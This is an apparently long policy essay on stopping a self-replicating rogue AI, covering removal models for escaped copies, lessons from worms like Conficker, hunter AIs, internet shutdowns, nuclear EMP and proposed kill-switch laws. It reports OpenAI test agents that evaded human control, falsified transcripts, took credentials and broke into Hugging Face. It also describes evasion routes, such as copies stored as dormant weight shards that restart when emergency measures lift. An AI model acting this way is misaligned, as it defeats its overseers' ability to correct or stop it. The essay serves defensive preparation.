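| Withdrawing chip licences | The chips have the control, and nobody has stolen the signing key | Works if the AI can't reach the key or alter the chips | Also stops copies on licensed chips, but not on other hardware |

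## Could copies that have spread across the internet be removed?

Once an AI is running on other people's computers, shutting down the building it came from doesn't stop the other copies. Defenders would have to find the machines running them, which belong to strangers in many countries, and clean or disconnect each one. They would probably miss some. How much that matters depends mainly on how fast the missed copies can spread.

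### Searching once and searching again

Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. The chance of finding every copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows:

*100 copies: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

*1,000 copies: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004*

If defenders had a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would miss ten out of 1,000 on average. To have a 95% chance of finding all 1,000, they would need a 99.995% chance of finding each one, assuming the chances are independent.

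This sounds hopeless, but it describes a single search. Defenders can search again, while the copies they missed can make more copies. Let *b* be the average number of new copies that each running copy makes per day, and *d* the daily rate at which defenders remove copies. Starting from *N₀* copies, the expected number after *t* days is:

*N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)*

If *b* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.2, then 1,000 copies fall to an average of about one after 69 days. How long the last few survive depends on luck. There would be about a 61% chance that none was left by day 69, and the defenders would have to keep going until about day 108 to be 99% sure they had removed them all. If the two rates are swapped, the population doubles every week.

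Missed copies tend to die out when removal is faster than copying. If copying is faster, the ten copies that escaped the search would grow back to 1,000 in about 46 days. But after a week there would be only about 20, and a second search then would leave an average of 0.2. Repeated searches work very well unless the same copies escape each time, for example because they are in a country whose government won't cooperate.

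### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that copies never run out of computers. Suppose instead that only 10,000 reachable machines can run the model, and that copies attack them at random. With *b* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.1, the population would level off at about 5,000, because half of all attempts would hit machines that already had a copy. Defenders could make the population shrink by securing more than half of the 10,000 machines, even if they got no better at finding copies, because copying would then be slower than removal.

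If all the copies use the same program to communicate, a flaw in that program could also let defenders disable thousands at once. But if they all hide in the same kind of place, a search that misses one copy will probably miss the rest.

Defenders also improve with practice. Suppose copying starts faster than removal, with *b* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.1, but *d* rises by 0.01 every day as defenders share what they learn. The population would peak at about 1,650 on the tenth day and fall to an average of one by day 49. An AI could cancel this gain if it got better at hiding just as quickly.

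Copies might also help each other. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, added collaboration to a formula of this kind. In their model, a group of *N* agents works together on breaking into more computers, and its chance of success, *p(N)*, rises with the size of the group because the agents can divide up the search for a way in. After a success, the group adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. In the time that one attempt takes, it loses a fraction *μ* of its members. The group grows only if:

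*p(N) > μ/κ*

In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, so it shrinks. The success rate rises slightly as groups get larger, reaching 20% at about 463 agents. Groups above that size grow, even though no single agent has become more capable. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would wrongly conclude that the model could not sustain a population.

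The threshold could also help defenders. In this example, they would only need to reduce the population below 463, and the remaining agents would dwindle at the ordinary rate of loss. They might not have to remove any agents. If 1,000 agents were collaborating and defenders split them into ten groups of 100 that couldn't communicate, every group would be too small to sustain itself.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and it is not evidence that any real population is near a threshold. It assumes that computers don't run out and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, which seems unlikely. There is also very little data to fit it to. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16 agents.

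### What happened to earlier worms and botnets

People have been removing self-spreading programs for more than fifty years. The table covers five well-known cases since 1988. The infection counts are estimates, some rough.

| Program | Computers infected | What defenders did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | About 6,000 | Circulated repairs within about a day | Almost nothing after a few days |
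| Conficker (2008) | Almost 9 million by January 2009 | Blocked the web addresses it used to get instructions | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
| GameOver Zeus (2011) | 500,000 to 1 million | Redirected its traffic to their own servers in June 2014 | About two thirds of the infections six weeks later, and a new version |
| Emotet (2014) | 1.6 million in the ten months before the takedown | Seized its servers in January 2021 and sent out an uninstaller | Few infections at first, but criminals rebuilt it that November |
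| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 | Registered a web address that made it stop | Locked files, and dormant copies more than a year later |

The Morris worm infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. University programmers analyzed it and wrote fixes almost immediately, and restarting a machine removed the worm. Most of the infected machines had a skilled administrator who wanted them clean. But some administrators had disconnected their sites to protect them, so they received the repair instructions late.

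The Conficker worm is the best-documented case, and is much less encouraging. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. SecurityWeek reported estimates that it may have infected almost nine million computers by January 2009. Each infected machine checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions, so the worm's author needed to register only one of them to control the machines. A group of companies and researchers worked out the list in advance and blocked the addresses every day.

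The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred countries' domains. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, the defenders had less than three weeks to prepare. They largely succeeded, and members of the group regard cutting off the worm's author as their biggest success and failing to clean the infected computers as their biggest failure.

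Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how slowly the Conficker worm disappeared from infected computers. It spread until it ran out of vulnerable machines, around the end of 2010, and then infections fell by a median of 37% a year across 62 countries. At that rate, a million infections would take nearly 30 years to fall to one. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it ran on, so its victims were apparently less likely than average to replace their computers.

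Part of the reason is that Conficker had become harmless to the computers it infected. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, while others were soon reinfected after removing the worm. The providers also had little reason to spend money on a botnet that nobody controlled. But the infected machines were still vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the internet addresses with GameOver Zeus infections also had Conficker, though this figure may be too high because several computers can share an address.

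The WannaCry worm was stopped sooner, by luck. It locked people's files for ransom and spread to about 150 countries in a day. Before running, each copy tried to contact a meaningless web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it for about $10 to track the infections. He learned only afterwards that this had stopped the worm from spreading. We can't count on an AI having such a switch.

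### Copies that need no instructions

In most of these cases, defenders did far better at cutting infected machines off from the people controlling them than at cleaning the machines. Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Emotet all relied on instructions from criminals. Without new instructions, a million computers could stay infected for years and do little harm. Copies of a capable AI wouldn't need anyone's instructions, so cutting them off from their creator might not make them harmless.

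The copies might also be harder to remove. Guan and colleagues found that individual attacks by their AI-driven worm often failed. But the worm had no single point of failure, and it was resilient because its copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked.

Their design did have a weakness. Machines without a GPU relied on captured machines with one, so defenders who found the GPU machines could have disabled the rest. The same approach might work against any population in which many small programs share a few running copies of a large model.

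Copies that cooperate must accept messages from one another, so defenders can also try to read those messages or send false ones. Police used this approach against GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that passed instructions directly to one another. There was no central server to seize, so investigators added their own machines to the network and got the infected computers to connect to them. A capable AI might require digital signatures on its messages, but defenders who captured one copy could look for its signing key.

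### Scarce chips

A worm like Conficker could run on almost any Windows computer, but a leading AI model needs a dozen or more data-centre chips, and most such chips are in places that governments could find. According to Barnett, the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. A handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, so new chips are easier to track than those that buyers already have.

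The scarcity of suitable hardware helps defenders by limiting how many copies of a large model can run outside tracked sites and by giving the hardware's owners a reason to look for intruders. Conficker's victims lost little and often didn't notice the infection. But two H100 chips rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so if someone else's AI secretly ran on a cloud company's pair, the company would lose roughly $3,700 to $5,800 a month. Removal should therefore be much faster on these machines than it was for Conficker, although a copy that used only idle time could escape notice for longer.

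Still, even a small share of untracked chips could run many copies. If the world had 20 million data-centre chips and governments knew where 99% of them were, the remaining 200,000 could run about 15,000 copies of a model that needs 13 chips per copy. Barnett warns that smuggled chips are especially hard to find because smuggling leaves no formal records, and that governments may hide some of their own chips in military data centres. He expects the absolute number of chips held by scattered owners to rise unless governments intervene.

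Some of the necessary tracking is already possible. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that no technical obstacle prevented governments from tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or from inspecting data centres periodically. They rated chips that report their own location and monitoring of consumer computers lowest. Governments could therefore make a fairly good list of places where a large model might run, but they have no comparable way to watch ordinary computers.

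### What falling costs mean for removal

This advantage shrinks as smaller, cheaper models gain abilities that only large ones have now. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

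A 13-fold fall in cost doesn't mean a model needs one thirteenth of the hardware, because some of the savings come from better chips and more efficient ways of serving many customers at once, which don't make the weights smaller. If the whole improvement came from smaller models, a model as capable as today's terabyte model would fit on a single H100 after a year. If the weights shrank only 3.6-fold a year, an equally capable model would take up about 21 gigabytes after three years, which a top gaming card can hold.

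On either assumption, an AI that needs a server room today could run on some home computers within a few years. Air and colleagues warn that containment becomes much harder once AIs can replicate themselves on cheap hardware. Defenders could no longer start from a list of data centres. They would depend on home users to remove the copies, and some home users left the Conficker worm on their machines for six years.

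Lower costs also help defenders, who could use the newest models to search networks and repair flaws, while most escaped copies would be older or smaller models. Automatic cleaning would matter most, since it doesn't depend on the owner's attention. Asghari and colleagues found that countries where more people used unlicensed software had far more Conficker infections, probably because those users often turned off automatic updates. They recommended installing security updates by default on every machine. But a small model could still survive if it found enough machines that nobody was defending.

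### Sending an AI to hunt an AI

If ordinary cleaning failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumed the AI had spread worldwide, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, but later told Hall that these could be enough for the kind of incidents seen so far.

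The least destructive option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into the machines running the rogue AI and remove it. A cruder version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power with pointless calculations.

A hunter would need to hack into the infected machines and defeat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements conflict, because an AI with tight restrictions might lose to one with none. But the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than his other two options, though he calls them highly speculative.

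A modest precedent for a hunter AI is Welchia, a far simpler program released in August 2003. It was a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install the patch that would keep Blaster out. Its author apparently meant to help, but Welchia generated so much traffic while looking for machines that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Emotet's uninstaller was safer because police sent it only to machines that were contacting the servers they had seized.

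### Shutting down the internet

Cutting communications worldwide would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. The internet has no central switch, but Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it.

The networks that make up the internet exchange routing information through the border gateway protocol. If the largest international networks all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But to cause this, the US government would need control of nearly all of these networks, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the changes, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

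The domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use, is an easier target. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers. If these servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep temporary copies of the records. An AI could store the numbers it needs and keep using the network after people had lost the use of the web.

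Officials could also cut physical connections. There are more than a thousand internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, but a few sites carry much of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of that traffic. The rest would travel by other routes, including satellites and the private cables of large technology companies. He doubts that anyone could cut every connection quickly enough to stop a rogue AI.

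A partial shutdown might still limit the spread of copies. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, isolating groups of agents can make each group too small to grow, and slow connections would delay the transfer of large files. But hospitals, banks, power companies and emergency services also depend on the internet, and defenders would have to remove the copies without it. Losing network access slowed some repairs in 1988, and this outage would be vastly larger.

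### Nuclear explosions in space

The most extreme option in Vermeer's study is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, a pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long.

Vermeer doubts that this would reliably destroy the right computers. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The strongest effects of each explosion would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody could know the effect on modern electronics without trying it.

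The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to the computers themselves. Data centres with backup generators could then keep running longer than the hospitals and homes around them. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option makes sense only if the attack would harm the AI more than people's ability to fight it, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

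### Copies that wait

Stopping every running copy of an AI might not remove it. A set of weights stored on a disk uses no computing power and sends no messages, so searches for suspicious activity would miss it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, which stops it from acting freely, from neutralising it, which prevents it from coming back. If officials lifted their emergency measures after only containing the AI, it could start acting freely again.

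He describes how an AI might prepare for this. It could split its weights across many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that reads the news. When the program found reports that officials were relaxing the emergency measures, it would reassemble the model and start it with a prewritten prompt. The reassembled model might run very slowly, and getting access to so many devices would take long planning. Much more simply, someone could bring the AI back by accident if they restarted an infected server or restored a backup without knowing what was on it.

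Gruetzemacher therefore thinks hunter AIs would be more useful after containment than during the emergency. They wouldn't immediately cut off the power, chips or connections that a rogue AI needs, but they could search for what it left behind while it was less able to respond. He also suggests keeping restarted computers in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them.

The only sure method he describes is to keep some or all of the emergency measures in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected equipment. He considers this unlikely unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. Otherwise, people might tolerate the remaining copies and limit what they can do, as they did with Conficker. That took daily work by defenders in more than a hundred countries, even though Conficker gained new abilities only when its author added them.

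## Who could order a shutdown, and would they order it in time?

In most emergencies, the company running an AI system would decide whether to shut it down. Governments have much less practice at ordering shutdowns. When US officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to give the government a power designed for ordering shutdowns.

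### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of emergency shutdowns. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

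These companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department could order a company to do any of these things after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
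- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

| Situation | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| A company learns of an incident | It must report the incident within 15 days |
| The department issues an order | The company must preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it has complied, as soon as practicable |
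| The company objects | It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| The department reconsiders | It has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal |
| The company goes to court | It has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court in Washington |
| The company breaks the general rules | It faces a penalty of up to $2 million a day |
| The company disobeys an order | It faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day |

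Even the largest penalty might not persuade a company to shut down a system. A company that earned $30 billion a year from the system would take in about $82 million a day, so it could lose less by paying the penalty than by shutting the system down. The department would also have to offer the company a hearing before fining it. In an emergency, the department would do better to have the attorney general ask a court to enforce the order.

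The bill doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that discovered during an emergency that its kill switch was broken could apparently avoid a penalty by repairing it within that time.

The bill is not yet law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to introduce it again. Members have since proposed at least two related bills, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act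 nine days later.

### Systems and companies the bill would miss

The bill allows an order only after an incident. Concealment counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt, but an alarming ability doesn't. Lieu's press release attributes the June withdrawal to the two models' advanced hacking abilities and doesn't suggest that either had done any of the four things on the list. The Kill Switch Act therefore probably would not have authorised that withdrawal. A draft Senate bill takes the opposite approach and would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

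The $500 million test leaves out smaller companies, however dangerous their systems. The firm running the rogue agent in the Brown University scenario would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The model's developer might earn enough, but it can't turn the agent off. The data centre, the network companies or the electricity supplier could, but the bill would not give the department power to order them to do so.

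A model that a company uses only internally earns no revenue from outside customers, so it seems to fall outside the bill too. Read literally, the bill also excludes any newly released model, because such a model earned nothing the year before. Regulators could avoid that result by treating successive models as one system. They could also narrow the other gaps considerably, because the bill lets the department revise its definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

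It doesn't let the department revise the definition of an incident, which excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting to the government each time they succeed, but some of the most serious known incidents began in tests.

Outside tests, the definition is very broad. A strict official could have said that Summer Yue's email agent interfered with an instruction to shut down when it ignored her, although the bill requires any order to be proportionate. If companies reported every such case, the department would have to find the serious ones among thousands of trivial ones.

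### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and they said in their press release that the bill addresses the problems the incident caused. But the text on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, four days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its drafters were probably not thinking of agents that attack a real company during a test.

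The bill probably wouldn't have applied. OpenAI said the attack occurred during an internal evaluation, and most of the agents ran on a model it had never offered to customers. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was too new to have earned anything in 2025. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would have had the stronger argument about who is covered.

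Even if the bill had applied, it might not have helped. OpenAI identified the connection between its agents and Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. If OpenAI had instead recognised the 27 June alert as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

A shorter deadline would help only if the company knew that something was wrong. In a case like this, the bill would help mainly before the incident, if its rules led companies to build and maintain better ways of stopping their systems.

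### California, Europe and Britain

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was broader in two ways. Developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown before they began training a large model, so the bill would have covered unreleased models. Companies renting out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down models their customers were training or running. That would have given officials someone to call in cases like the Brown scenario. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but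 it doesn't require them to be able to shut down their models.

The European Union already has some shutdown rules. Its AI Act of 2024 requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, in most cases until as late as December 2027. The Commission can also ask developers of the most capable general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. These powers took effect in August 2026. But a model withdrawn from the European market can keep running elsewhere, and the Act largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

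Europe's reporting deadlines are tighter than the American bill's. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, which gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. Both deadlines are much longer than the hour or less that Palisade's agents needed to make a copy.

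In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for emergency shutdown powers (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available or if others developed the same thing abroad (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, citing the BBC).

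That argument is good for a model running in an American data centre, but weaker for an agent running in a British one or a system connected to British hospitals, where local action could prevent some of the harm.

The British government has since taken partial steps. In October it said it would look at using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and that officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office also promised, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to look at how companies could report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a government amendment followed on 19 October, with detailed rules and consultation to come later.

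None of this amounts to a kill switch. On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in Britain's AI safety framework (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The government doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

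### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Someone with the power to shut a system down still has to decide whether the danger justifies it. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if the system keeps running, *L* the loss that the disaster would cause, and *C* the cost of shutting the system down. Leaving it on has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth ordering when:

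*p > C/L*

If a shutdown would cost $5 billion and the disaster would cost $500 billion, a shutdown is worth ordering when the chance of disaster is above 1%. A decision-maker should then order it even when there is a 98% chance that nothing bad would have happened.

The threshold rises if the shutdown might fail. Let *s* be the chance that it would prevent the disaster:

*p > C/(s × L)*

If *s* is 50%, the threshold doubles to 2%. If the AI already has copies elsewhere and shutting down the original has only a 5% chance of helping, the threshold is 20%. People who doubt that a shutdown would work therefore have less reason to order one, which may give the AI time to make more copies.

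Cheaper measures are justified at lower probabilities of harm. Pausing a single test might cost $5 million, which would be worth paying if the pause avoided a 0.001% chance of a $500 billion loss. This is a good argument for the graduated measures that the American bill tells the department to consider, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities. A company could take a small step on weak evidence and a larger one as the evidence improved.

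The rule is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold for a $5 billion shutdown would be 0.005%. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.005% from one ten times smaller, and anyone who followed the rule literally might shut down systems constantly. At that scale, the rule is more useful for deciding how much to spend on preparation than for judging a particular alarm.

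### Should they wait for more evidence?

Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley told Hall that people might have to decide before they had all the information. Even with a good monitor, they can be very unsure. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspicious episodes is a real emergency, and that a monitor flags 90% of real emergencies and 5% of harmless episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, it would flag about 51, and on average 0.9 of those would be real. The chance that an alarm was real would therefore be 1.8%. That is above the 1% threshold, but almost all the shutdowns would be unnecessary.

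Officials who followed the rule correctly could therefore look incompetent. The disruption from each false alarm would be obvious, while a successful shutdown might leave little proof that there had been a threat. After a few expensive false alarms, the officials would probably demand stronger evidence before ordering another shutdown.

Waiting can also be the right decision. Suppose that a day's investigation would show for certain whether the emergency was real, and let *h* be the chance that a real emergency becomes unstoppable during that day. Waiting is cheaper than shutting down at once if:

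*p × (h × L + (1 − h) × C) < C*

With the same $5 billion and $500 billion, if there is a 2% chance that the emergency is real, waiting is better as long as *h* is below about 49%. If the chance is 10%, waiting is better only if *h* is below about 9%.

An agent confined to a company's own machines may be no harder to stop tomorrow than today, so *h* could be very small. But *h* could be large if the agent can reach its own weights and has somewhere to send them. An AI's ability to copy itself makes a late shutdown less likely to work and shortens the time people can reasonably spend investigating.

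### Who pays for a mistake

A company would apply the rule differently from the public because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion would bear the whole $5 billion cost of a shutdown. It would put its loss from the disaster at $50 billion, not $500 billion, so its threshold would be 10%, compared with 1% for the public. At any probability between the two, the public would want a shutdown and a company thinking only of its own finances would not.

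This helps explain Vermeer's complaint that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even when they have one. Competition weakens the incentive further, because customers may move to a rival during the shutdown and never return. If rivals' systems carry the same risk, a company also does less to prevent the disaster by shutting down only its own.

Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, says in the press release that developers able to monitor and stop their agents will win business from those who can't. That may be true when banks choose a supplier, but the prospect of winning business gives a company little reason to switch off a product while customers are using it.

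Those customers' dependence raises *C*. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world, and that organisations need to plan for it. If hospitals and banks had come to rely on a system so heavily that stopping it would cost $50 billion, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. A shutdown could also kill people, for example if a hospital lost the system it used to check prescriptions.

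Hospitals can limit the disruption from a shutdown by keeping an older model available or having staff practise doing the system's work by hand. Under the bill, the department would consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. These preparations cost money all the time but help only in an emergency, so companies and hospitals are likely to neglect them unless someone checks.

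A bank might also keep a second AI supplier, but this helps less if both suppliers' models share a fault or run in the same data centre. If an AI had spread through a hospital's network, the staff might have to disconnect the backup as well.

### Agreeing on the warning signs beforehand

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch depends on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. Without the right policies, he said, companies "have no prayer". The 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Elika Somani and colleagues, divides the response into detecting the problem, alerting the right people and then containing the system, and also calls for planning each step in advance.

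A system of warning levels could help people agree on what they are seeing. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose one in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to spot approaching threats, and separate possible warning signs from documented cases of them. They list seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

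The levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, when people's means of control have fundamentally failed. At level 1, researchers have seen the signs only in experiments or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, and level 3 means several such incidents that follow a consistent pattern. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

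The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on the scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents coordinated with one another to get around human control, falsified transcripts and took credentials they hadn't been given. Those actions match three of the signs, and the agents also harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. If two officials could reasonably place the same event three levels apart, the scale can't settle whether to order a shutdown. It would be more useful if it had separate ratings for severity and setting, and if companies had agreed what to do at each level.

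Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make this risk a national security priority. That seems like a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify shutting down any particular system, because that decision depends on the chance that the system is escaping control now, not the chance that some AI will one day.

Their institute also ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through a simulated loss of control. The institute concluded that people had a real gap in their knowledge of what such an incident could lead to. An official who first hears of self-replication during a crisis will probably spend the first hours learning what it means, and might reasonably hesitate to switch off a system that millions of people use.

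### Could a government misuse the power?

A company that shuts down its AI systems too rarely is protecting its own money, but when an official orders a shutdown, other people bear the financial loss, and the official's reasons may have nothing to do with safety. A government could use the power to punish a company that criticised it, help a competitor, or take a popular chatbot offline before an election.

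The House bill has some protections against this. The department must consult two other officials, keep its order proportionate, verify that the company has complied and report to Congress. But the president appoints the head of the department and both officials it must consult. The department also decides the first appeal against its own order, and can reject it by doing nothing for five days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the court to rule. The definition of loss of control is so broad that an official looking for a pretext could probably find one in the records of any widely used AI agent.

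In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Smith raises a similar objection to Britain's October amendment. It would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and penalise those that refused. The government also introduced it late, leaving little time for debate. Smith fears that developers would keep new models out of Britain, and cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

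The risk of abuse is a strong reason to limit the power to order a shutdown, but a weaker reason to have no shutdown law, since the US government forced the June withdrawal without one. A law that set out the grounds for an order and how to appeal it could make misuse easier to challenge, provided it replaced such improvised powers rather than adding to them.

Congress could also limit shutdown orders without slowing the first response. A company would have to stop its system immediately, but the order could expire after, say, 72 hours unless officials showed their evidence to a judge and the judge extended it. The department could also be required to publish its reasons once that was safe. These limits would work well for a false alarm or a political order, since the company could soon turn the system back on. In a real emergency, the judge would need to understand the evidence quickly,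 and some of it might come from logs that the AI had been keeping.

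## When would control have to be secured?

An official with clear legal powers and good evidence can still order a shutdown too late. A forced shutdown works only if people notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the AI system has put itself out of their reach:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to get out of reach*

Both times in this condition start when the system takes its first step towards getting out, such as opening its own weights file without permission. The system is out of reach once it has a running copy on a computer that its operator can't stop, or once it has disabled all the operator's controls over the original computers.

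People can shorten the left side by responding faster. They can also lengthen the right side with stronger sandboxes or slower connections, but they have to set these up beforehand.

### Thirty minutes and ten weeks

Suppose an agent starts copying a terabyte of weights out of its developer's data centre. A monitor alerts the staff after five minutes. They spend 30 minutes checking for a false alarm, as OpenAI's new rule allows, and one minute ending every running copy, so the agent is stopped 36 minutes after the copying began. If the data centre limits outgoing data to 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 22 hours, and the staff stop it long before it finishes. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer finishes in 13 minutes, while the staff are still checking the alarm.

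With a smaller model, the result could be very close. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to break into a server and start a copy there.

Staff can take far longer than five minutes to notice a problem. The OpenAI agents that later attacked Hugging Face began leaving notes for one another on 12 May 2026, and staff did not begin stopping the test until 19 July. These agents don't seem to have been trying to take their weights anywhere, but an agent that was trying to do so could have used the same delays.

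| Delay | Prepared staff | OpenAI's agents | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 minutes | 68 days | Monitors on every test, and a list of behaviours that staff must report |
| Deciding | 30 minutes | 5.5 hours | Warning signs agreed in advance, and someone on call with authority to stop the test |
| Acting | 1 minute | About 10 days to stop the last running copy | An up-to-date list of running copies, and practice |

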